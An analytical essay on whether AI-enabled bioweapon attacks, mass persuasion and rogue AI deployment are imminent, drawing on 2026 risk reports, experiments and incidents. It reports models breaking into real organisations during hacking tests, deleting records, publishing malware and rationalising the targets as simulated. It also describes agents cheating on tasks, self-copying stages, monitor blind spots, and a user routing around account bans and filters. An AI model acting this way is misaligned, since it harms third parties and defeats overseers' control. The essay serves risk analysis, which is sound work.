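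thezvi thinks several of these inputs are too low. Large states have often tried to develop biological weapons, and he would expect more of them to try if they thought they could succeed. He also finds the chance of an accidental release implausibly small. If five states attempted it instead of one in ten or fewer, the total would rise accordingly, and nobody has good data on how many would. Even the top of Anthropic's own range, a 2% chance per decade of something worse than COVID-19, would justify a large effort to prevent it. "Low" in these reports is a statement about probability, and it is compatible with a very high expected loss.

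### Five cases from September 2026

Tests can show what a model could do, but not whether anyone is trying to misuse it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed no company had published such evidence before.

All five cases involved working scientists, and several had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Three cases concerned viruses and two toxins. The research could also have led to vaccines or medicines, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any scientist meant harm. The cases looked suspicious partly because the scientists got around blocks on their countries and, in one case, a researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the material vague in official progress reports.

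Anthropic's filters had mixed results. In one virus case, they blocked the first requests that Anthropic noticed. In another, they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. In the third virus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters mostly did not interrupt the toxin work, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and this was expert research on new compounds.

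Banning the accounts had limited effect. One group ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. The operator also arranged for another company's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. One developer's safeguards can therefore push a determined user to a competitor without stopping the work.

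Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases are among the most notable it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is. Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. But they make the skilled-team threat model less hypothetical, because scientists with laboratories and state support went to some trouble to use American AI models for this kind of research. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones at this level, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to verified users.

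### Hands-on skill, materials and motive

Sceptics think test scores make an attack by novices look much closer than it is. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe a technique, but a beginner still needs practice to carry it out. The gap between a fourfold advantage on computer-based tasks and a doubtful 1.4-fold advantage in the laboratory fits this view well.

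In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. Their counterexample is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn some dangerous skills alone, but that may not hold for virology, and we can't infer from one success how many others failed.

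The laboratory studies are a better reply. In the large trial, five people in the internet group finished the central tasks without a teacher or AI. In a pilot study Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory work, whether or not they had Claude. Tacit knowledge seems to stop most beginners, but not all of them. A group that could recruit 20 committed students wouldn't need most of them to succeed.

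Materials are a more serious obstacle than these studies can show. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and delivered the supplies that participants requested. A real attacker would have to get both without attracting attention, and would have to work with something dangerous. As Anthropic argues, cheaper equipment has made it easier for attackers to get what they need, but supplier checks can make it harder. The trial's completion rates of 5% to 7% therefore don't estimate how many novices could make a weapon, even with the same skills and eight weeks.

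The sceptics' best point may be that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. thezvi, who is not a sceptic about AI risk in general, expects no such attack until well after AI has made one possible for some of the people who would want to carry it out. If he is right, several years without an attack would be weak evidence that the ability doesn't exist. Motive is also more common among states. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state that builds a biological weapon may never intend to release it, because a contagious disease could spread back to its own population, but the weapon could still escape by accident.

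### Which parts of imminence are in place?

The two kinds of attacker lack different things:

| What an attack needs | Novice with a known weapon | Skilled team with a new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A capable enough model | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement; no laboratory trial of 2026 models to confirm it | Partly: significant help is possible, but not a replacement for scarce experts |
| Access to its help | Partly: filters block the most dangerous requests | Partly: much dual-use research gets through |
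| Someone willing to attack | Very rare | State programmes probably exist; willingness to release a weapon is doubtful |
| Materials and a laboratory | Usually missing | Often in place |
| Weak public defences | Yes | Yes, and probably weaker against something new |

The biggest change has been in AI's ability to help novices. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that one of its models had this ability, and about a year later it judged that one did. An attacker still needs a motive that very few people have, a place to work and a way past the filters. No published evidence suggests that such a person is close to acting, so an attack by an AI-assisted novice isn't imminent in the sense that the police would use the word.

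The filters are the least certain of these obstacles. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models, despite their safeguards. Anthropic's filters have improved since then, but thezvi notes that the UK's AISI finds new ways around them more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do. Filters also don't stop someone from using an equally capable open model.

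Skilled teams already have more of what they need, so AI matters less to whether they could attack at all. It would mainly shorten their work or spare them from recruiting a rare specialist. Whether they attack depends mostly on whether they decide to use the weapon, a decision AI companies can't observe and can do little to influence. The companies' usage records might still give governments early notice of undisclosed research.

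Preparation is urgent because better outbreak detection, faster vaccine production and reliable checks on suppliers all take years to put in place, while Anthropic's assessment of what its models could do for skilled teams changed within six months. By the lead-time test, governments that lack these defences should be building them now, even if no attack comes for a decade.

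## Is mass persuasion a catastrophic threat or a gradual harm?

AI is already good at changing people's minds. In experiments published in 2026, it beat champion debaters, and governments and private firms have used it to produce propaganda. People disagree about whether this could lead to a catastrophe or only to slower damage that a society can notice and correct, and OpenAI has changed its position twice.

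### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated models by how persuasive they could be at almost no cost. A model rated "medium" could be as persuasive as an ordinary opinion article or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. One rated "high" could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and dramatically affect elections. One rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place.

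Around that time, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and promised to continue investigating influence operations, which are campaigns that try to sway the public while hiding who is behind them. It also supported bills in Florida and California on showing where AI-made content comes from.

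Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion before release. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told them this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a weapon. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about companies dropping risks from consideration just as their models came close to posing them.

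In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI still sets no level of manipulative ability that would delay a release. It says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

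The new name also covers less. A chatbot that changed a million minds with accurate facts would have counted as persuasive in 2023, but might not count as distorting behaviour.

### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Changing survey answers would not be enough. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

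Unlike OpenAI, Google has been building tests. A company representative told Axios that these included studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In one such study, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The researchers scored how often the model attempted manipulation separately from how well the manipulation worked. This is useful because a developer may be able to train a model to manipulate less often even if its attempts would still succeed.

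Google recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that gives dangerous help with biology or hacking. But it argues against more expensive protection for the manipulative model, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's preference for monitoring depends on much the same assumption.

### Could people reverse the damage?

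thezvi disputes that assumption. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, he could find only one of its criteria that might technically justify the decision, the one requiring harm to be immediate or impossible to put right. He thinks persuasion could meet it. A society corrects a mistake when enough people recognise it and want to act, and successful persuasion could remove that wish. An AI that could convince almost anyone of anything could also convince them that it had no such power.

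The strength of this argument depends on how many people remain unpersuaded. Ordinary propaganda leaves plenty of journalists, judges and political opponents who don't believe it and can organise against it. An AI at OpenAI's old "critical" level might leave very few. OpenAI's reply makes sense for a model that moves opinions by several points, and thezvi agrees that society has to deal with much of that. But he thinks the danger of losing the ability to correct course begins well below the critical level, and that a company should track it long before then.

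Persuasion can also do damage that lasts after voters change their minds back. A campaign only has to sway them on polling day, but the government they elect stays in power for years. If that government weakened the courts or cancelled the next election, voters would have no easy way to remove it. A persuader with less than superhuman skill could cause this lasting harm, but only if the election were close and the winner ruthless.

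### How persuasive is AI in a conversation?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a model argued for it. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by a model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

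Personalization and larger-scale training increased persuasion less than is commonly feared. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, and training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence had a larger effect, making it 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to be persuasive did.

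The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading one. For each reply, the small model wrote at least 12 candidates, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't quite show that someone with only a laptop could do the same. But it suggests that safeguards on the largest models won't stop people from making smaller models highly persuasive.

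The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to make things up produced more of them but no detectable gain in persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of accurate ones.

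Opinions about policy may be easier to move than votes, so Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, they found that the conversations moved people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

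### AI against human experts

In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI was any better at persuasion than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent difference between persuasion by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and persuasion by humans in an experiment with 5,267 people.

By June 2026 the evidence suggested that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who helped to choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

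| Persuader | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. A messaging service could in principle impose the same limit easily, but a campaign using its own software could ignore it.

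AI also persuaded people to donate, raising more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But those canvassers had to work by text, and none of these results show that AI would outperform a person canvassing door to door.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these models would be well above "medium", since they clearly beat a randomly chosen person. It is harder to judge whether they would count as "high", the level of a country-wide change agent. Such a person needs followers, and a model that wins every debate may still have no audience.

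### The cost of a changed vote

Karnofsky's proposed measure, the cost per changed vote compared with ordinary campaigning, takes this into account. Researchers have already estimated that cost for television advertisements and canvassing, so AI can be compared with them.

Suppose a conversation costs 10 cents to run and changes one vote in 20. Each changed vote then costs $2, which sounds like a revolution in campaigning. But if the campaign must first spend $20 on advertising to get each person to start the conversation, the cost rises to $402. Making the AI free would save only $2 of that. Making it twice as persuasive would halve the cost to $201. (These figures are invented.)

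Most experiments leave out the $20 because the researchers pay people to take part. They are still good evidence that AI has made persuasive conversation cheap. The debaters earned £30 an hour before bonuses, or about £7 for a typical 14-minute conversation. But the experiments provide little evidence about the total cost of a vote, which depends on how many people would talk politics with a machine without being paid.

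### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach its users without paying for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could do. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

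For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once in a session. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate had a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on votes.

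Much of the problem was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. This explains only part of the gap. If the hidden arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks therefore seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

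This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a country's politics. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, so opinions about well-known candidates might move even less. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it a much better chance to persuade them than someone who asks about a household budget. A real company could also keep trying for years, although the weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

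A company could also persuade users more openly, at the risk of getting caught. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues argue that such open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

### What influence operations have achieved

Propagandists have so far used AI mostly to produce more material with fewer people. Anthropic described nine influence operations it found on Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators included governments, state media and firms that sold influence to clients.

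In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts commented on its content. The network supported different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on the client. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real readers.

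Another operator, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, built a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It combined census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and ran about a thousand fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Artificial views don't change votes, and Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities.

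Anthropic rated both operations two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. The operations that reached more people already had an audience. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic scored four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day and other news outlets carried it. Russian state media also used Claude to prepare stories for Moldovan audiences, and a former editor there spread false claims about the president before the September 2025 election. AI made these newsrooms more productive, but they could have reached the same audiences without it.

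The record probably makes such operations look somewhat weaker than they are. Anthropic often bans an operator before its campaign has built an audience, can't see what happens on other companies' models, and has limited ways to measure a live campaign. A campaign with few views may still have had a large effect on the people it reached. One operation copied a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, which could do serious harm without reaching a large audience.

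Anthropic's evidence stops before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment during that campaign, but they tested persuasion about a policy rather than a candidate, so neither source can show whether AI changed an election result.

### From a few points to a catastrophe

A shift of a few points can decide a close election. If voters are evenly split on a proposal, a hidden campaign that wins over 1% of the opponents moves the vote to 50.5–49.5. But an election won unfairly doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless the winner goes on to cause deaths or losses on a huge scale that the loser would not have caused.

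Opposing arguments would normally shrink the effect. In most of these experiments, people heard an AI argue one side and then answered a survey straight away. In an election, the other side can use the same models, and voters also hear from friends and journalists. If both campaigns used equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out, although voters could end up hearing many more false claims.

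The danger is greatest when one actor controls the most persuasive AI and can keep rivals from answering. A government that already censors its press could require every chatbot in the country to support it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could favour a party in ways outsiders could not easily measure. Karnofsky points out that letting everyone use AI for politics would remove rule-breakers' advantage, but could make it easier to turn money or computing power into political power. Mass persuasion is therefore most plausible as a catastrophic threat when it helps someone take or keep power.

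A much smaller audience might also be enough. Karnofsky treats a large jump in persuasive ability as a warning that an AI could talk a developer's own employees into bypassing its security. Those employees work with the model every day, so the difficulty of finding an audience would offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about the people who check AI systems for hidden aims. This danger falls under loss of control, but tests of mass persuasion could provide early evidence of it.

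### Is it imminent?

Mass persuasion avoids many of the difficulties of a biological attack. It requires no laboratory or dangerous materials, capable models are widely available, including open ones, and many governments and companies are willing to use them. AI-assisted propaganda is already happening, not merely imminent.

A catastrophe from mass persuasion looks much further off. No model in these experiments came close to being able to convince almost anyone of anything, since even the estimated maximum effect was 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Persuaders also have to compete for people's attention, and in open societies their opponents can reply. These protections are weakest where one government or company controls most of what people see, and better models could weaken them elsewhere.

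Some defences against mass persuasion take much longer to prepare than others. A developer can ban a propaganda network within days of finding it. Checking whether a developer is steering its own users takes longer, because outsiders would need access to the chatbot's instructions and records, and a law guaranteeing that access could take years. Anthropic has found an operator preparing fake grassroots posts for Kenya's 2027 general election, so any defence that takes more than a few months to build would need to be under way now to be ready in time for that vote.

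## How close is a rogue deployment?

In early 2026, AI agents inside the largest AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR concluded this after studying the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Models have improved a lot since then, and several have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. None of those break-ins was a rogue deployment, but they required some of the same abilities.

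### Inside or outside the developer's computers

An external rogue deployment begins when a model's weights leave the developer's computers and a person, or the model itself, runs them somewhere else. The developer can no longer switch that copy off, but it needs enough specialised chips to run on, money to pay for them and a way to stay hidden.

An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own computers, so nobody has to steal the model or the chips. The agents may also be close to the developer's most sensitive work, such as training its next models. The developer can shut them down quickly, but only if it finds them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its Mythos Preview model, assessed internal and external rogue deployments separately.

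An agent can break a rule without starting a rogue deployment. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes a file it was told to leave alone. The company started that agent, knows it is running and can expect it to stop when the job ends. If the agent also sets up a second agent that keeps working without anyone's knowledge, the second agent is a small rogue deployment.

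### What a rogue deployment needs

A rogue deployment requires an AI that can work alone for long periods and has access to computers. The AI also needs a goal or instruction that leads it to escape oversight, and the people responsible for it must fail to notice or stop it.

METR (2026) reports that AI agents can already complete on their own some programming tasks that would take people weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. Such a task has a clear goal, and nobody is trying to interfere. An agent running a hidden operation for months would also have to deal with unpaid bills, failing machines and people looking for it.

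AI models can often get access easily inside an AI company. In April, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview widely for research, training and security. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, so the company couldn't rely on limited access alone to rule any of them out.

It is less clear that a model would have a reason to escape oversight. A thief or a dishonest employee could instruct it to. Without such an instruction, it might still acquire extra computing power to finish a difficult job. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people they have solved a problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Cheating shows that agents will break rules to succeed, but not that they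 would have a reason to keep running after the task ends.

METR assessed agents' means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment in February and March 2026. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment "highly robust" against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

The four companies gave METR unusual access, including to their models' unedited reasoning. But each could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered too weakly supported and not very relevant. These conditions are more likely to have made the published account too favourable than too alarming.

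### Tests of self-copying

An AI that escaped its developer would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how AI agents might multiply, acquire resources and hide in many separate groups of computers. According to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of that work, the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down all the groups.

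*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AISI, tests the skills a rogue deployment would take. It divides self-copying into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running, and covers these stages with 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

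Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. That might be enough if failures went unnoticed, but a failed attempt to copy a model's weights could alert the developer. A real escape would also require success at every stage. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

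In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its self-copying tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The models of late 2026 are more capable still, so the early failures on RepliBench offer little reassurance about them. METR nevertheless gave a specific threshold for rogue replication lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability. Those abilities would also matter for internal rogue deployments, including ones in which the AI never copies its weights.

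### The break-ins of 2026

Before they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A later search found a fourth incident.

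Meta confirmed a similar case, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported another, involving Google's Gemini, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had switched off the usual hacking safeguards and told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, they did. Anthropic described what followed in a September assessment:

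| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
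| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack.

AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5, this time after deliberately giving the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. We can't tell from this how often Claude would do the same in ordinary use, because AISI had asked it to hack something and the model's usual safeguards were switched off.

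### Why the break-ins were warnings

People started each of Anthropic's test runs, and a single copy of Claude worked on the assigned exercise. Anthropic found no sign that Claude coordinated with other agents, hid evidence or pursued a goal beyond the task. It also reported no case of Claude copying itself to other computers. OpenAI's models came closer to a rogue deployment because they broke out of an environment designed to contain them. But a model that attacks another company over the internet can still be running on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off.

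The incidents are warnings because the models showed several of the abilities that a rogue deployment requires. Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a service it needed, and obtaining resources is one of the stages in AISI's self-copying tests. People were also slow to notice. Anthropic didn't discover the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August. It had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the first disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusions on its own.

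Anthropic came to see the incidents as more serious. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, mainly because Claude had repeatedly described its targets as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 records to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

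Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so they could behave better on the real internet than the 30% figure suggests.

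A reckless model could start a rogue deployment without intending to escape. thezvi relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI might carelessly launch helper agents. If nobody tracked them, they could keep running after the original task ended. Anthropic's threat model excludes "honest mistakes", so its risk rating might not cover such an accident.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating covers the risk that a misaligned AI's actions will make a later catastrophe more likely. Rogue deployments are one way this could happen, and sabotage of safety research is another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August Risk Report raised it to "low".

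Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments supported a "very low" rating for the main risks it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The company didn't conclude that Claude had a hidden plan to cause a catastrophe. It also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and thezvi points out that the overall rating couldn't be lower than that.

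The rating also came before Anthropic finished investigating. Anthropic published its detailed assessment of its own incidents in September and its assessment of the AISI case in October. Because "very low" and "low" have no probabilities attached, an outsider can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or grew tenfold.

Much of Anthropic's case depends on its claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight without leaving signs. The absence of signs is good evidence that nothing is seriously wrong if that claim is right, but much weaker evidence if it is wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail in that case.

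### METR's agreement in October

In October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

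The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Their agreement with the rating is therefore useful, but they didn't independently investigate how Claude behaves inside the company.

If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, a more capable model could raise it without being more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows a developer's first argument for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to add evidence from monitoring, access restrictions and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. METR's review suggests that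 this additional evidence wasn't yet strong enough to support the rating on its own.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

By November, some people close to the companies thought these limits were disappearing. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside both companies. They told her many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

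Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and offer the public only products built on them. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the risks, and some who knew the models feared profit would come before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent training delay to allow for more security. It also disputed that withholding a model solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

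Anthropic's objection is right about rogue deployments. Keeping a model private makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but an internal rogue deployment would start inside the company. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5 in some respects and which it had no plans to release.

The staff reports are hard to weigh. Mills had many sources, but they were anonymous, and worried staff may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. "Difficult to control" could describe anything from a model that cheats on its tasks to one that tries to escape. Still, these sources knew about models that outsiders can't test, and their account fits METR's forecast that rogue deployments would become more robust during the year.

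### The case that the threat is remote

An AI would have to do many things right to run a lasting rogue deployment, and in the break-ins, AIs did only some of them. It would need a goal of escaping oversight that outlasted its task, computers it could use for months, and a way to avoid detection throughout. A copy running outside the AI company would also need the model's weights, which are among the things AI companies guard most closely.

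Anthropic adds that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts and get caught during at least one. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each. The company would then have about a 99% chance of catching at least one, after which it could look for the others and change its safeguards.

This argument assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. If a monitor misses the first attempt because of a blind spot, it may miss the next 19 for the same reason. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the break-ins, one kind that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Other monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Having several kinds of monitor therefore matters more than having many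 copies of the same one.

thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, since it found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. He isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and rejects its argument that the damage would probably be limited if one succeeded. Catching one attempt in 20 is enough only if the other 19 can be undone.

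### The case that it should come before misuse

Some people would rank rogue deployment above misuse because it may be irreversible. A criminal who uses AI can run out of money or go to prison, but if METR's threat model is right, a network of AI copies could keep earning money and replacing the copies it loses.

The total damage from a rogue deployment could depend heavily on how quickly governments can shut it down. Suppose, as an invented example, that one causes $20 billion of damage a year. If governments shut it down within a year, it is a serious incident but much less harmful than a pandemic. If that takes 50 years, the total reaches $1 trillion, even if the AI never becomes more dangerous.

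An internal rogue deployment could do lasting damage in less time by sabotaging the company's next models. The company might delete the original agents but keep using models those agents had altered. Anthropic's threshold for this threat concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The danger would grow as companies hand more of their AI research to models.

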